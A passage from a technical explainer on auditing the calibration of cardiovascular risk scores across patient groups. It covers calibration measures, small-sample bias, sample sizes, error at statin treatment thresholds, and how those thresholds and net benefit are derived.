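The slope b is 1 if the predictions have the right spread. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, as in group C, where b is 0.7. A slope above 1 means they are too close to the average.

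Van Calster and colleagues estimate the intercept, a, with the slope fixed at 1. A positive intercept means the model underestimates risk, the opposite of the sign convention for signed average error. This intercept is 0.40 in group B and about 0.01 in group C. But some papers estimate the intercept and slope together, as *Using tree-based ensemble methods to produce a population-based mortality risk score* does for deaths in Ontario, and the resulting intercept can't be interpreted without the slope. Estimated this way, the intercept in group C is −0.694. If the slope were 1, that would mean people's true odds of an event were half the predicted odds, but with a slope of 0.7 it is compatible with an average error near zero.

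The intercept is also hard to translate into numbers of patients. In group B, the intercept of 0.4 adds 1.4 percentage points to a score of 3% and 8.2 to a score of 25%. The intercept and O/E can also rank groups differently when the groups' risk levels differ. When Van Calster and colleagues tested a model that predicts whether ovarian tumours are malignant, the intercept was 0.81 and O/E was 1.23. Group B's intercept is about half that, but its O/E is larger.

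"Calibration slope" can also mean the slope of a straight line fitted to outcomes plotted against predicted risks. *Estimating disorder probability based on polygenic prediction using the BPC approach* uses the term this way for predictions from genetic data. For group C, the two definitions give almost the same value, 0.70 for the logistic slope and 0.69 for the linear one. For group B, the logistic slope is 1.00 and the linear slope is 1.33, because a constant shift in log-odds produces larger errors in percentage points at higher scores. A paper could therefore correctly report the spread in group B as perfect or as a quarter too narrow, depending on which definition it used.

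Neither slope is enough by itself. Group B has a perfect logistic slope but the worst calibration of the three groups. Stevens and Poppe (2018) made this point in a conference abstract, *The calibration slope does not necessarily measure calibration*, after finding that 30 of 40 recent papers explicitly interpreted the slope as a measure of calibration. Their later review, *Use and misuse of the calibration slope* (2020), found that 17 of 33 validation papers used the slope as their only measure of calibration.

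The intercept and slope together describe only a straight line on the logit scale. If a score is accurate for people at low and high risk but wrong in between, the line will partly hide the error.

### Average absolute error

To stop errors from cancelling, an auditor can ignore their direction before taking the average. The oldest method sorts people into bins by score and compares the mean prediction with the event rate in each. The result is the expected calibration error (ECE):

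ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × | observed rate in bin m − mean score in bin m |

Here nₘ is the number of people in bin m. For group C, a separate bin for each score gives an ECE of 1.30 points. Five bins, each 20 points wide, give 0.67 points, because the first bin combines the scores of 3%, 6%, 9% and 15%, whose errors partly cancel. A single bin gives 0.05 points, the absolute value of the signed error.

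Equal-width bins work poorly for cardiovascular scores because most patients have low predicted risk. With 15 equal-width bins between 0% and 100%, a common choice in machine learning, 65% of the people in the example would fall in the first bin. Bins with equal numbers of people avoid this problem. *KAISEN* (2026), an auditing method for clinical risk models, calculates ECE both ways and reports whether the results agree. It also reports the largest error in any bin, since an average can hide large errors in some bins. In group C, the largest error is 6.2 points, at a score of 25%.

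The alternative is to fit a smooth calibration curve ĝ and average its distance from the score. This is the average calibration error, usually called the integrated calibration index (ICI):

ICI = (1/n) × Σ | ĝ(sᵢ) − sᵢ |

The true value is 3.10 points in group B and 1.30 in group C. Two related measures, E50 and E90, describe how the error varies among patients. They are the median and 90th percentile of the absolute error, and they equal 2.7 and 5.8 points in group B and 1.2 and 2.1 in group C. *Graphical calibration curves and the integrated calibration index (ICI)* extends all three measures to competing risks, which matters in groups with many deaths from other causes.

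The measured error depends on how the auditor fits the calibration curve. Pfohl and colleagues used a logistic regression on the logit of the score. This method recovers the curves of groups B and C exactly but would miss a more complicated shape. Flexible methods, such as splines or local regression, can fit such a shape, but in a small group they also fit chance variation.

The ICI doesn't show whether a model overestimates or underestimates risk, so an auditor should report the signed error alongside it. If the two are equal in size, as in group B, all the errors are in the same direction. If the ICI is much larger, as in group C, overestimates and underestimates are cancelling out in the signed error.

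*Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* reports an O/E of 1.00 for Black, white, male and female patients, but an ICI of 1.5 points for Black patients and 0.8 to 1.2 for the other groups. Cancelling errors may also explain this result. The paper attributes the higher ICI in Black patients to their clinical diversity. It describes them as a large group, so chance error from small numbers is an unlikely explanation. The O/E of 1.00 is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because a logistic regression that includes race and sex as predictors produces exactly that result in the data used to fit it.

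### Summarising the gaps between groups

An audit of many groups usually needs a summary of how much they differ. One option is the largest gap, which is the highest group value minus the lowest. Another is the standard deviation across groups:

SD = √[ (1/K) × Σₖ (mₖ − m̄)² ]

K is the number of groups, mₖ is the measure in group k, and m̄ is the unweighted mean of the group values. Some software divides by K − 1 instead of K, which gives a noticeably larger result when there are few groups.

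| Measure | A | B | C | Largest gap | SD across groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed average error (points) | 0.00 | −3.10 | −0.05 | 3.10 | 1.45 |
| O/E ratio | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.01 | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| Logistic intercept (slope fixed at 1) | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Logistic slope | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Average calibration error (points) | 0.00 | 3.10 | 1.30 | 3.10 | 1.27 |

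Both summaries measure how much calibration error differs between groups, not how large it is, so they would be zero if all three groups had group B's error. The standard deviation also gives a group of 500 people the same weight as one of 500,000.

Another weakness of the largest gap is that it grows with the number of groups. If ten groups are equally well calibrated and each estimate has a standard error of 1 point, the largest gap between their estimates will average about 3.1 points by chance alone, as much as the real gap in the table. With two groups, it would average 1.1 points. The largest gap across 40 small groups is therefore not comparable with the gap between men and women.

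Two groups can have different average errors even when a given score corresponds to the same risk in both. Suppose a fourth group has the same event rate as group C at every score but includes more high-risk people, with 10%, 20%, 30%, 25% and 15% of its members at the five scores. Its signed average error is +1.2 points, compared with −0.05 in group C, only because more of its members have scores at which the equation overestimates risk. An auditor can check whether a gap comes from the calibration curves or the mix of patients by averaging both groups' errors over the same distribution of scores.

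### Why small groups can look worse

In a small sample, chance inflates absolute error, whereas signed error is as likely to be too high as too low. Even when a score is perfectly calibrated, the observed event rate will be slightly above or below the prediction, and absolute error counts a difference in either direction.

Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, call this folding, since taking absolute values folds the negative half of the distribution onto the positive half. Suppose the true error at one score is e and its estimate has a normal distribution with standard error σ. The expected absolute error is then

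E|ê| = σ × √(2/π) × exp(−e² / 2σ²) + e × [2Φ(e/σ) − 1]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When the true error is zero, this reduces to 0.80σ, so the apparent error depends only on the sample. When the true error is several times larger than σ, the bias almost disappears.

Applied to the three groups, with one bin for each score, the formula gives these expected results:

| Group | True average error | Expected estimate, 1,000 people | Expected estimate, 10,000 people |
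|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0 points | 1.4 points | 0.5 points |
| B | 3.1 points | 3.2 points | 3.1 points |
| C | 1.3 points | 1.9 points | 1.4 points |

If group A were a minority with 1,000 people in the data and group C a majority with 10,000, the expected average error would be 1.4 points in both. An auditor would see no difference between a perfectly calibrated group and a miscalibrated one. If both groups were perfectly calibrated, the minority would appear to have about three times the majority's error.

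The same effect appears in real data. Sadatsafavi and colleagues fitted a model to 8,830 patients from the GUSTO-I trial and tested it on random samples of other patients, repeating this 100 times. The mean ICI was 1.30 points in samples of 500 and 0.44 in samples of 32,000, though the models and the patient population were the same. In *Towards unraveling calibration biases in medical image analysis* (2023), an audit of a medical imaging model, most calibration measures changed significantly when the researchers cut the test set of light-skinned patients to the same size as the set of dark-skinned patients. *meval* (2025), a statistical toolbox for performance analysis, therefore describes ECE as ill-suited to comparing subgroups.

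Sadatsafavi and colleagues propose a correction that needs only the fitted calibration curve and its standard errors. The correction multiplies the observed ICI by a single factor k between 0 and 1. This factor is the value for which the formula above would predict the observed ICI if the true errors were k times the estimated ones. If the observed ICI is no larger than a perfectly calibrated score would produce by chance, k is zero.

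In simulations of perfectly calibrated models, the correction reduced the average ICI from 2.45 points to 0.83 when the researchers drew the curves by local regression. In the GUSTO samples of 500, it reduced the ICI from 1.30 points to 0.67, which is closer to the value in large samples but still too high. When the true error was large, it sometimes overcorrected slightly. Sadatsafavi and colleagues tested the correction only on data where everyone's outcome was known. Most ten-year cardiovascular data have incomplete follow-up, which the researchers say needs separate study.

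Poor calibration in minorities may still be real. Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023) developed a measure with less of this bias in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* and used it to audit a model that predicts depression from a national registry. The groups with worse calibration still tended to be small. The remaining bias could explain some of this, but so could a lack of data on those groups when the model was built, and a raw ICI cannot separate the two explanations.

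### Confidence intervals and sample size

Auditors usually use the bootstrap to obtain a confidence interval for these measures. From a group of n people, the auditor draws n at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The auditor refits the calibration curve to this sample, recalculates the measure and repeats the process. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results are the limits of a 95% interval. Petersen and colleagues used 200 draws within each group, and Pfohl and colleagues used 1,000.

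Pfohl and colleagues sampled people with and without events separately. For calibration, it is better to sample them together. Separate sampling keeps the number of events nearly constant, which removes much of the uncertainty about the event rate that is compared with predicted risk. For the worst-performing group, they took the worst value across groups in each draw instead of choosing one group in advance, which allows for a different group being worst in another sample.

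Petersen and colleagues advise reporting each group's interval without differences or ratios, so that people who know the field can decide which gaps matter. This keeps the detail visible, but readers who compare intervals by eye often wrongly assume that overlapping intervals mean the groups don't differ. When the audit's main purpose is to find out whether two particular groups differ, reporting an interval for the difference is more direct.

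Ordinary bootstrap intervals fail for the ICI when calibration is good, because each bootstrap sample has its own upward bias and the interval can never include zero. Sadatsafavi and colleagues suggest applying their correction within every bootstrap sample, which allows some results to be exactly zero. Nobody has yet checked how often the resulting intervals contain the true value.

For O/E, a formula gives the uncertainty before the auditor collects any data. Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold*, set out the required number of people as

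n = (1 − φ) / (φ × SE²)

where φ is the expected event rate and SE is the target standard error of ln(O/E). With an event rate of 7.5% and 1,000 people, the standard error is 0.11, so a perfectly calibrated score could easily produce an O/E anywhere from 0.80 to 1.24. Narrowing that range to about 0.91 to 1.10 requires a standard error of 0.05:

n = 0.925 / (0.075 × 0.05²) ≈ 4,930 people, with about 370 events

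Whittle and colleagues give a similar formula for the logistic slope:

n = I₁ / [ SE² × (I₁ × I₃ − I₂²) ]

Here p is a person's true risk, and I₁, I₂ and I₃ are the group averages of p(1 − p), p(1 − p) × logit s, and p(1 − p) × (logit s)². In group A these are 0.0665, −0.151 and 0.382. A 95% interval 0.3 wide requires a standard error of about 0.077, which takes about 4,400 people. The audit needs about 4,930 people, the larger of the two sample sizes.

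That number applies to each group, not to the whole dataset. In an example from *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size*, the recommended minimum sample for developing a kidney injury model is 511 patients, but only about 40 of them would be Black and 13 Asian. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) note that researchers can set precision targets within minority groups in *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models*. Their method can also find the sample size that gives, say, a 90% chance of meeting the target, rather than one that meets it only on average.

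Incomplete follow-up further increases the number of people needed. If only one person in five has a known ten-year outcome, 4,930 known outcomes require roughly 25,000 people, and unequal weights can raise that number. Even the 88,100 Asian women in the insurance claims were slightly too few. Pfohl and colleagues kept only a quarter of the cohort for testing, and about 19% of Asian women had known outcomes, which leaves roughly 4,300. The formula requires about 4,600 at that group's event rate of 7.9%.

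Many validation studies still rely on rules of thumb that call for 100 events and 100 non-events, or 200 of each for a calibration curve. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, consider these a starting point because they don't account for the model or the setting. In simulations for a model that diagnoses deep vein thrombosis, *External validation of clinical prediction models* found that the 95% interval for the slope was on average 0.46 wide with 100 events and 0.33 wide with 200. An interval 0.46 wide centred on group C's slope of 0.9 would run from 0.67 to 1.13, so it could not distinguish that slope from the perfect value of 1.

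Riley and colleagues also recommend simulating 100 or more datasets of the planned size, assuming perfect calibration, and plotting all the resulting curves together. The spread shows how far a single curve could stray by chance. They say the curves should at least be close together near the scores at which doctors make decisions. Their example, a model of worsening Covid-19 in hospital patients with an average risk of 43%, needed 949 patients, and the simulated curves still varied by 5 to 15 percentage points across most of the range. Statin thresholds are only a few points apart, so an audit of a cardiovascular score needs curves that are much closer together.

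### What to report for each group

Van Calster and colleagues call calibration plots with confidence intervals the key tool for assessing calibration, because a plot shows how large the errors are, in which direction, and at which predicted risks, while a single number combines all of this. They suggest separate plots for groups chosen in advance as one way to assess fairness. They advise against the Hosmer-Lemeshow test, an older significance test for calibration, because it doesn't show the direction or size of the error, and in a very large sample even a trivial error can be statistically significant.

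A clear report would give the numbers of people, events and known outcomes in each group, along with the signed error in percentage points and the O/E ratio with its direction stated. If it includes an ICI, Sadatsafavi and colleagues recommend correcting it for upward bias. The report should also name the type of slope and the method used to draw the curve. Riley and colleagues would also include the reasoning behind the sample size, including the event rate, score distribution and precision that the researchers assumed.

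## Measuring calibration error at the treatment threshold

A guideline that recommends a statin at a score of 7.5% depends on the score being accurate at 7.5%. An error at 2% or 30% matters much less to that decision, because the patient's true risk is usually on the same side of the threshold as the score. Average measures of calibration give most weight to the most common scores, which in primary prevention are low. In the invented groups A, B and C, 40% of people score 3% and only 5% score 25%, so a large error at high scores barely affects the average.

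*Investigating Real-world Consequences of Biases in Commonly Used Clinical Calculators* (2023) gives a real example from a different score, CHA2DS2-VASc, which predicts stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. In Stanford's hospital records, this points system discriminated best among Hispanic patients, with a C statistic of 0.73 compared with 0.66 overall. But under a 2014 guideline that recommended anticoagulants from a score of 2, Hispanic patients also had the highest stroke rate among those who would have been left untreated, at 3.3%, because their stroke rate at a score of 1 was unexpectedly high. A 2020 guideline used the same score but raised the threshold for women by one point. Under that guideline, the stroke rate among Hispanic patients who would have been left untreated was 1.8%, the lowest of any racial or ethnic group.

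### Threshold calibration error and the implied threshold

Threshold calibration error (TCE) is the error at the point where the doctor makes the decision:

TCE = t − g(t)

Here t is the treatment threshold and g(t) is the event rate among people whose score is t. As with signed average error, TCE is negative when the score underestimates risk at the threshold and positive when it overestimates it. The event rate g(t) is also the implied threshold, the true risk at which members of the group qualify for treatment. If calibration at the threshold differs between groups, their implied thresholds differ even when a guideline sets one threshold for the score.

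These are the results for groups B and C at the thresholds that US statin guidance used until 2026:

| Group | Threshold, t | Implied threshold, g(t) | TCE (points) | Score at which true risk is t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 7.5% | 10.8% | −3.3 | 5.2% |
| B | 20% | 27.2% | −7.2 | 14.4% |
| C | 7.5% | 7.9% | −0.4 | 6.9% |
| C | 20% | 15.9% | +4.1 | 27.1% |

Group C's signed average error is only −0.05 points, but its members enter the high-risk band at a true risk of 15.9%, compared with 27.2% for group B. At the 7.5% threshold, group C's error is small and in the opposite direction, so auditors cannot use results from one threshold to judge calibration at another.

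The last column gives the inverse of the calibration curve, g⁻¹(t), the score at which a group's true risk reaches t. Pfohl and colleagues use it to calculate what they call calibrated net benefit, the net benefit of treating people from that score instead of from t. If the calibration curve is logistic, with intercept a and slope b, the inverse has a simple formula:

logit g⁻¹(t) = (logit t − a) / b

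TCE describes what happens under the existing guideline, whereas the inverse gives the cut-off a group would need. Adding the TCE to the threshold does not give the inverse. In group C, it would give a cut-off of 24.1%, where the true risk is still only 18.3%. In group B, it would give 12.8%, where the true risk is 18.0%, so the correction would go too far.

The inverse also requires a curve that rises at every score. If a flexible curve dips, two or three scores can have a true risk of 7.5%. In a low-risk group, the curve may never reach 20%. TCE has neither problem, although a dip near the threshold suggests that the estimate is unstable.

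### Estimating the curve near a threshold

To estimate TCE, an auditor fits a calibration curve to each group, weighting for incomplete follow-up, and reads the event rate off the curve at each threshold. Bootstrapping gives a confidence interval, provided the auditor re-estimates the censoring weights in every resample. Subtracting one group's bootstrap estimates from another's gives an interval for the difference between the groups. If deaths from other causes are common, the curve should estimate cumulative incidence, using the methods in *Graphical calibration curves and the integrated calibration index (ICI)*.

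Scores are continuous, so perhaps nobody in the data has a score of exactly 7.5%. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) explain in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* that this makes the expected calibration error of a continuous score impossible to estimate reliably in many practical cases. The same difficulty applies to the error at one score. Any estimate of TCE therefore has to use data from people with other scores, and the methods differ in how far those scores can be from 7.5%.

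A logistic curve is precise because it uses data from the whole group. For 4,930 people (the sample size from the earlier calculation) with group A's scores and perfect calibration, the curve's 95% interval for the event rate would be about ±0.8 percentage points at 7.5% and ±2.7 points at 20%. The most local alternative is to count events only among people whose predicted risk is within one point of the threshold. If 5% of the group were that close to 7.5% and 1% were that close to 20%, the intervals would be about ±3.3 and ±11 points.

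The logistic curve's precision depends on the true curve being a straight line on the logit scale. Suppose group A's score were accurate except at 9%, where 12% of people had events. A logistic curve would estimate an event rate of about 9.6% there and miss most of the three-point error, even with a larger sample. Rossellini and colleagues give an example in which logistic recalibration leaves a calibration error no matter how much data is used. Isotonic regression, which assumes only that the event rate never falls as the score rises, has a guaranteed limit on the same error in finite samples.

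Splines and local regression are between these extremes. A restricted cubic spline joins several curved pieces and continues as a straight line at each end. Local regression (loess) fits a separate line around each score, giving the most weight to people with the closest scores. Both can detect a bump at 9% if enough people have similar scores. At 20%, where scores are sparse, the spline may simply extend the trend from lower scores, and loess may have to include people at 12% or 15% to get enough data. Sadatsafavi and colleagues note that these methods are approximately unbiased when the true curve is smooth, except near the ends of the range of predictions, where a 20% threshold often falls.

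An auditor can reasonably choose a logistic curve and one flexible curve before seeing the results, and report both. If the curves agree at the threshold, the logistic estimate is more precise. If they disagree where there are many patients, the flexible curve is more credible. If they disagree where there are few patients, the auditor cannot determine the size of the error from the data and should say so.

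When data come from several hospitals or cohorts, calibration may differ between them. *Clustered Flexible Calibration Plots For Binary Outcomes Using Random Effects Modeling* (2025) notes that no way of drawing a calibration curve for such data is commonly accepted, and proposes three methods based on meta-analysis or random effects. Ignoring the clusters can make the interval at the threshold too narrow.

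Another option is to measure error over a range of scores. Rossellini and colleagues define cutoff calibration error as

sup over intervals I of | E[(Y − S) × 1{S ∈ I}] |

where S is the score and Y is 1 if the person has an event and 0 if not. For each range of scores, this takes the average error multiplied by the share of people in the range, and reports the largest result. It is much easier to estimate than error at a single score. They also prove that if it is small, no other treatment rule that rises with the score could do much better than the existing threshold.

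The average error over a range of predictions can have the opposite sign from the error at the threshold. In group C, people who score above 7.5% have a mean prediction of 13.9% and an event rate of 12.1%, so the score overestimates their risk by 1.8 percentage points on average. But at 7.5% itself, it underestimates risk by 0.4 points. An auditor who reported only the error above the threshold would conclude that members of group C qualify for treatment too early, when they qualify slightly late.

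Like the ICI, absolute TCE is biased upward in small groups, so the group with the largest absolute TCE may just be the one with the fewest patients. Reporting signed values with confidence intervals avoids this problem.

### How many patients are near the threshold

Total sample size can give a false impression of how much is known at a threshold. Wright, McCoy and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility by Subgroup*, calculated both US scores for primary care patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Of 145,719 adults seen in 2023, 50,123 had the necessary data and no other reason to take or avoid a statin. Among the 36,430 of them who were not already on one, the ASCVD scores were as follows:

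| 10-year score | PCE | PREVENT |
|---|---|---|
| Under 7.5% | 26,889 | 34,351 |
| 7.5% to under 20% | 8,063 | 2,070 |
| 20% or more | 1,478 | 9 |

Nine people with a 20% risk would have about two events in ten years, so an estimate of PREVENT's calibration at 20% in this population would rely almost entirely on extrapolation. Even the 1,478 people with PCE scores above 20% are too few to divide into groups. If Black patients made up 11% of them, as they did of the whole cohort, there would be about 160, and the interval for their event rate would be roughly ±6 percentage points, even with people well above the threshold included.

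Plots that divide these patients into tenths by score would also fail to show calibration at 7.5%. Only 5.7% of the patients had a PREVENT score of 7.5% or more, so the event rate in the top tenth would cover all of them along with many people below the threshold.

The number of people near a threshold also determines how many patients an error affects. When Wright and colleagues replaced the PCE with PREVENT, the mean score fell by 10.7 points in patients aged 70 to 75 and by 0.9 points in those aged 40 to 49. But among patients not on statins, the younger group had the larger relative loss of eligibility at the 7.5% threshold (97.8%). Most of the older patients had PCE scores far above the threshold, so many remained above it after a large drop. An auditor should therefore report how many people in each group score within one or two points of the threshold, how many of them have known outcomes,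 and how many had events.

No simple formula gives the sample size needed for ten-year outcomes with incomplete follow-up, so Riley and colleagues recommend simulating datasets that include the expected length of follow-up and censoring. Extra patients may help less than expected. In their Covid-19 example, the spread of the curves across most of the range was 5 to 15 points with a sample of 949 and still 5 to 10 points with 2,137.

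### Reading the error at 3%, 5% and 10%

The 2026 lipid guideline's lower thresholds apply to PREVENT-ASCVD, so an auditor needs a new calibration curve for that equation. The auditor cannot convert an estimate of calibration error at 7.5% on the PCE into one for PREVENT-ASCVD. The 7.5% threshold for blood pressure drugs applies to total CVD, so the auditor needs a third curve for that outcome.

An error of one percentage point is 5% of the risk at a threshold of 20%, but 10% of it at 10%, 20% at 5% and a third at 3%. TCE in points therefore tends to look smaller at the new thresholds even when the score is no more accurate. If the curves of groups B and C described PREVENT-ASCVD, the results would be:

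| Threshold | Group B: true risk | Group B: TCE | Group C: true risk | Group C: TCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4.4% | −1.4 points (47% of t) | 4.2% | −1.2 points (40% of t) |
| 5% | 7.3% | −2.3 points (46% of t) | 6.0% | −1.0 points (20% of t) |
| 10% | 14.2% | −4.2 points (42% of t) | 9.7% | +0.3 points (3% of t) |

Group B's TCE at 3% is a fifth of its TCE at 20%, but it is larger relative to the risk. Group C's main problem at the old thresholds was overestimation at 20%, but at the new ones it is underestimation at 3%, where the group's true risk is close to group B's.

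The new thresholds are also closer together, so a small error can move patients into a different band. Group B's true risk reaches 5% at a score of 3.4%. Most of its members with scores between 3% and 5% therefore have a true risk high enough for the guideline to recommend starting a statin, but their scores place them in the band where doctors only consider one.

Whether lower thresholds need more data depends on how the auditor defines precision. The table shows how many people with known outcomes are needed close to the threshold if the auditor simply counts events among them:

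| True risk | For a 95% interval of ±1 point | For a 95% interval of ±10% of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1,120 | 12,400 |
| 5% | 1,820 | 7,300 |
| 7.5% | 2,670 | 4,740 |
| 10% | 3,460 | 3,460 |
| 20% | 6,150 | 1,540 |

A margin of one percentage point is adequate at a 20% threshold but poor at 3%, where the true risk could be anywhere from 2% to 4%. A relative margin is more useful at the lower thresholds, but it requires a much larger sample.

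More patients have scores near the new thresholds, which partly makes up for this. *Changes in statin therapy eligibility under the 2026 versus 2018 dyslipidemia guidelines* (Spitz, Metlock and colleagues, 2026) applied PREVENT-ASCVD to a national survey of adults aged 30 to 79. It found that 14.6% had scores from 3% to under 5%, 19.2% from 5% to under 10%, and 9.4% at 10% or more. If scores are spread evenly within each band, between 5% and 6% of adults are within half a percentage point of the 5% threshold. Finding 1,820 of them would take about 33,000 people with known outcomes. The insurance claims that Pfohl and colleagues used had known outcomes for only about 17,000 Asian women.

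Most research cohorts are much smaller. Saldivar Murphy, Hershey and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline on ASCVD Reclassification and Statin Recommendations*, tested the new thresholds in 6,098 members of the Multi-Ethnic Study of Atherosclerosis, a US cohort that enrolled people from 2000 to 2002. They counted these events over a median follow-up of ten years:

| PREVENT-ASCVD score | People | Events |
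|---|---|---|
| Under 3% | 1,935 | 26 |
| 3% to under 5% | 1,090 | 40 |
| 5% to under 10% | 1,743 | 131 |
| 10% or more | 1,330 | 169 |

The ratio of observed to expected events was between 0.81 and 1.15 in every band, which Saldivar Murphy and colleagues describe as good calibration. But the second band had only 40 events, so the 95% interval around its 3.7% event rate runs from about 2.7% to 5.0%, which is wider than the band. Black participants had 30% of all events in the study. If they had the same share in this band, the estimate for them would depend on about 12 events, and even a perfectly calibrated score could easily produce a ratio from about 0.6 to 1.8.

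The ratios are also averages over whole bands, so they can hide errors at the thresholds. In the band from 5% to under 10%, a score with group C's curve would underestimate risk by a fifth at the lower end, where the guideline begins to recommend a statin, and be nearly right at the upper end. The ratio for the band would show only a modest underestimate.

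## What miscalibration does to treatment decisions

At the old statin threshold of 7.5%, members of the invented group A start treatment at a true risk of 7.5% and members of group B at 10.8%. How much this harms group B depends on what a statin does for people whose risk lies between those two figures. Leaving them untreated does little harm if a statin's benefits only just outweigh its harms at 7.5%, but much more if a statin is already worth taking at 3%, as the 2013 panel's own figures suggest.

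### Where 7.5% and 20% came from

Stone and colleagues estimated ten-year event rates from the placebo groups of three statin trials in people without cardiovascular disease, and took side effect rates from meta-analyses. According to *The Meaning of Thresholds* (Foryciarz, 2021), the panel considered thresholds of 5% and 7.5% because these matched event rates in the trials' control groups. It then compared the number needed to treat (NNT) with the number needed to harm (NNH) at each threshold. The NNT is how many people must take a statin for ten years to prevent one heart attack or stroke, and the NNH is how many must take it to cause one extra case of diabetes.

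The panel assumed that a moderate-intensity statin cuts ASCVD risk by about 30% and a high-intensity one by about 45%. Among 1,000 people treated, a moderate-intensity statin causes about one extra case of diabetes a year, and a high-intensity statin about three. Over ten years, the NNH is therefore about 100 at moderate intensity and 33 at high intensity, whatever the patient's cardiovascular risk. The NNT falls as risk rises:

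| True 10-year risk | NNT, moderate intensity (NNH 100) | NNT, high intensity (NNH 33) |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 111 | 74 |
| 5% | 67 | 44 |
| 7.5% | 44 | 30 |
| 20% | 17 | 11 |

At 5%, a high-intensity statin causes more cases of diabetes than it prevents heart attacks and strokes. At 7.5%, both intensities prevent more events than they cause cases of diabetes, which Foryciarz gives as the reason the panel chose that level. Data from the Multi-Ethnic Study of Atherosclerosis support the comparison. Crawford reports that 127 of the 1,742 participants who became eligible under the 2013 guideline (7.3%) had an event within ten years. For a moderate-intensity statin, that gives an NNT of 49 and an NNH of 111.

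But 7.5% is above the risk at which the two numbers are equal. Foryciarz puts that point at about 2.5% for moderate-intensity statins and 6% for high-intensity ones. The rounded figures in the 2013 guideline give slightly higher values, 3.3% and 6.7%. The 2026 panel repeated the calculation with a 35% reduction at moderate intensity and the same NNH. The curves in its graphs, published in Guideline Central's *Dyslipidemia 2026* (2026), cross at about 3% and 7%.

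Even these figures give a case of diabetes the same weight as a heart attack or stroke. Stone and colleagues wrote that a heart attack or stroke is a "much greater harm", but did not quantify the difference. If diabetes were half as bad as either, the break-even point for a moderate-intensity statin would fall from 3.3% to 1.7%. For 7.5% to be the break-even point, a case of diabetes would have to be more than twice as bad as a heart attack or stroke, or the drug would have to cause other harms of that size. The panel found only about one extra case of muscle disease and one extra haemorrhagic stroke per 10,000 people. Foryciarz therefore describes 7.5% as expert consensus rather than the result of an optimisation.

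Other experts have set higher thresholds. The US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel that advises on preventive care, used the same equations but set its main threshold at 10% in *Statin Use for the Primary Prevention of Cardiovascular Disease in Adults*, and advised doctors to offer statins selectively between 7.5% and 10%. In the model of benefits and harms in *Statins for primary prevention of cardiovascular events in people with HIV*, the break-even point was 13.8%. Experts disagree partly about facts, such as how often statins cause diabetes, and partly about values, such as how much a healthy person should mind taking a daily pill.

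Some doctors told Foryciarz that the panels had set the thresholds to allow for known errors in the PCE, but Foryciarz found no sign of this in the guidelines. The 2026 panel relied on good calibration when it set the threshold for considering treatment at 3%, "given that the PREVENT-ASCVD equations accurately predict ASCVD risk" (Guideline Central's edition). In a group where PREVENT is miscalibrated, a score of 3% does not correspond to the trial event rate that justified the threshold.

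By 2018, trials had shown that people whose LDL cholesterol fell further had fewer events, and Foryciarz explains that the panel added the 20% threshold to stress intensive treatment for those at highest risk. Many patients with scores between 7.5% and 20% would already be taking a moderate-intensity statin, so an error at 20% mostly affects the dose.

### Deriving the best threshold

Pfohl and colleagues derive the best threshold from a statin's benefit and harm. Suppose treatment cuts everyone's risk by the same proportion r, and its side effects and inconvenience do as much harm per person as k heart attacks or strokes. A person with score s has a true risk of g(s), so the expected gain from treatment, measured in events, is

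gain = r × g(s) − k

The gain is positive when the true risk is above the break-even risk, b = k/r. With a relative reduction r of 30% and a harm k of 0.01 events per person, b is 0.01/0.30, or 3.3%. The best treatment threshold is g⁻¹(b), the score at which true risk reaches b, which equals b when the score is well calibrated.

Pfohl and colleagues estimated r from cholesterol levels. They assumed that each 1 mmol/L (39 mg/dL) drop in LDL cholesterol cuts ASCVD risk by 22%, and that 20 mg of atorvastatin lowers LDL by 43%. Average LDL among patients in their insurance claims was 3.01 mmol/L, so

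r = 1 − (1 − 0.22)^(3.01 × 0.43) = 27.5%

Scores in these data were almost unrelated to LDL, so it was reasonable to use one value of r at every score. But r could still differ between groups. The formula gives an r of 23% for a group with an average LDL of 2.5 mmol/L and 35% for one with an average of 4.0 mmol/L. If the harm of treatment were the same in both groups and b were 7.5% at the overall average LDL, the break-even risk would be about 8.8% in the low-LDL group and 5.9% in the high-LDL group. The two groups would then need different thresholds even if the score were perfectly calibrated in both.

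The assumption of constant harm is weaker. *A fibrosis-informed refinement of the intermediate-risk stratum for statin allocation* cites a meta-analysis that found one extra case of diabetes for every 255 people treated for four years, which is close to the guideline's one in 100 over ten years. But according to Guideline Central's edition of the 2026 guideline, people who develop diabetes because of a statin almost always had prediabetes already. So k is smaller for someone with normal blood sugar, and a statin is worth taking at a lower cardiovascular risk. Researchers also disagree about the size of the effect. *Projections of incident atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease and incident type 2 diabetes* tested increases in diabetes risk from 11% to 55% in its model.

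### Net benefit and calibrated net benefit

Net benefit adds up the gain across everyone a rule would treat. The version that Pfohl and colleagues use for statins simplifies to

net benefit = r × (share of people treated) × (R − b)

where R is the rate at which the people selected for treatment would have events without it. The result is the number of events prevented per person in the population, after subtracting the harms of treatment.

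Many papers use an older version from decision-curve analysis, a method that compares treatment rules over a range of thresholds:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × b/(1 − b)

Among people above the threshold, TP is the number who would have an event and FP is the number who would not; n is the size of the population. Both versions favour the same threshold, because the first is the second multiplied by r(1 − b). Researchers have used net benefit to judge the PCE itself, as in *Clinical Utility Gains from Incorporating Comorbidity and Geographic Location Information* (2022).

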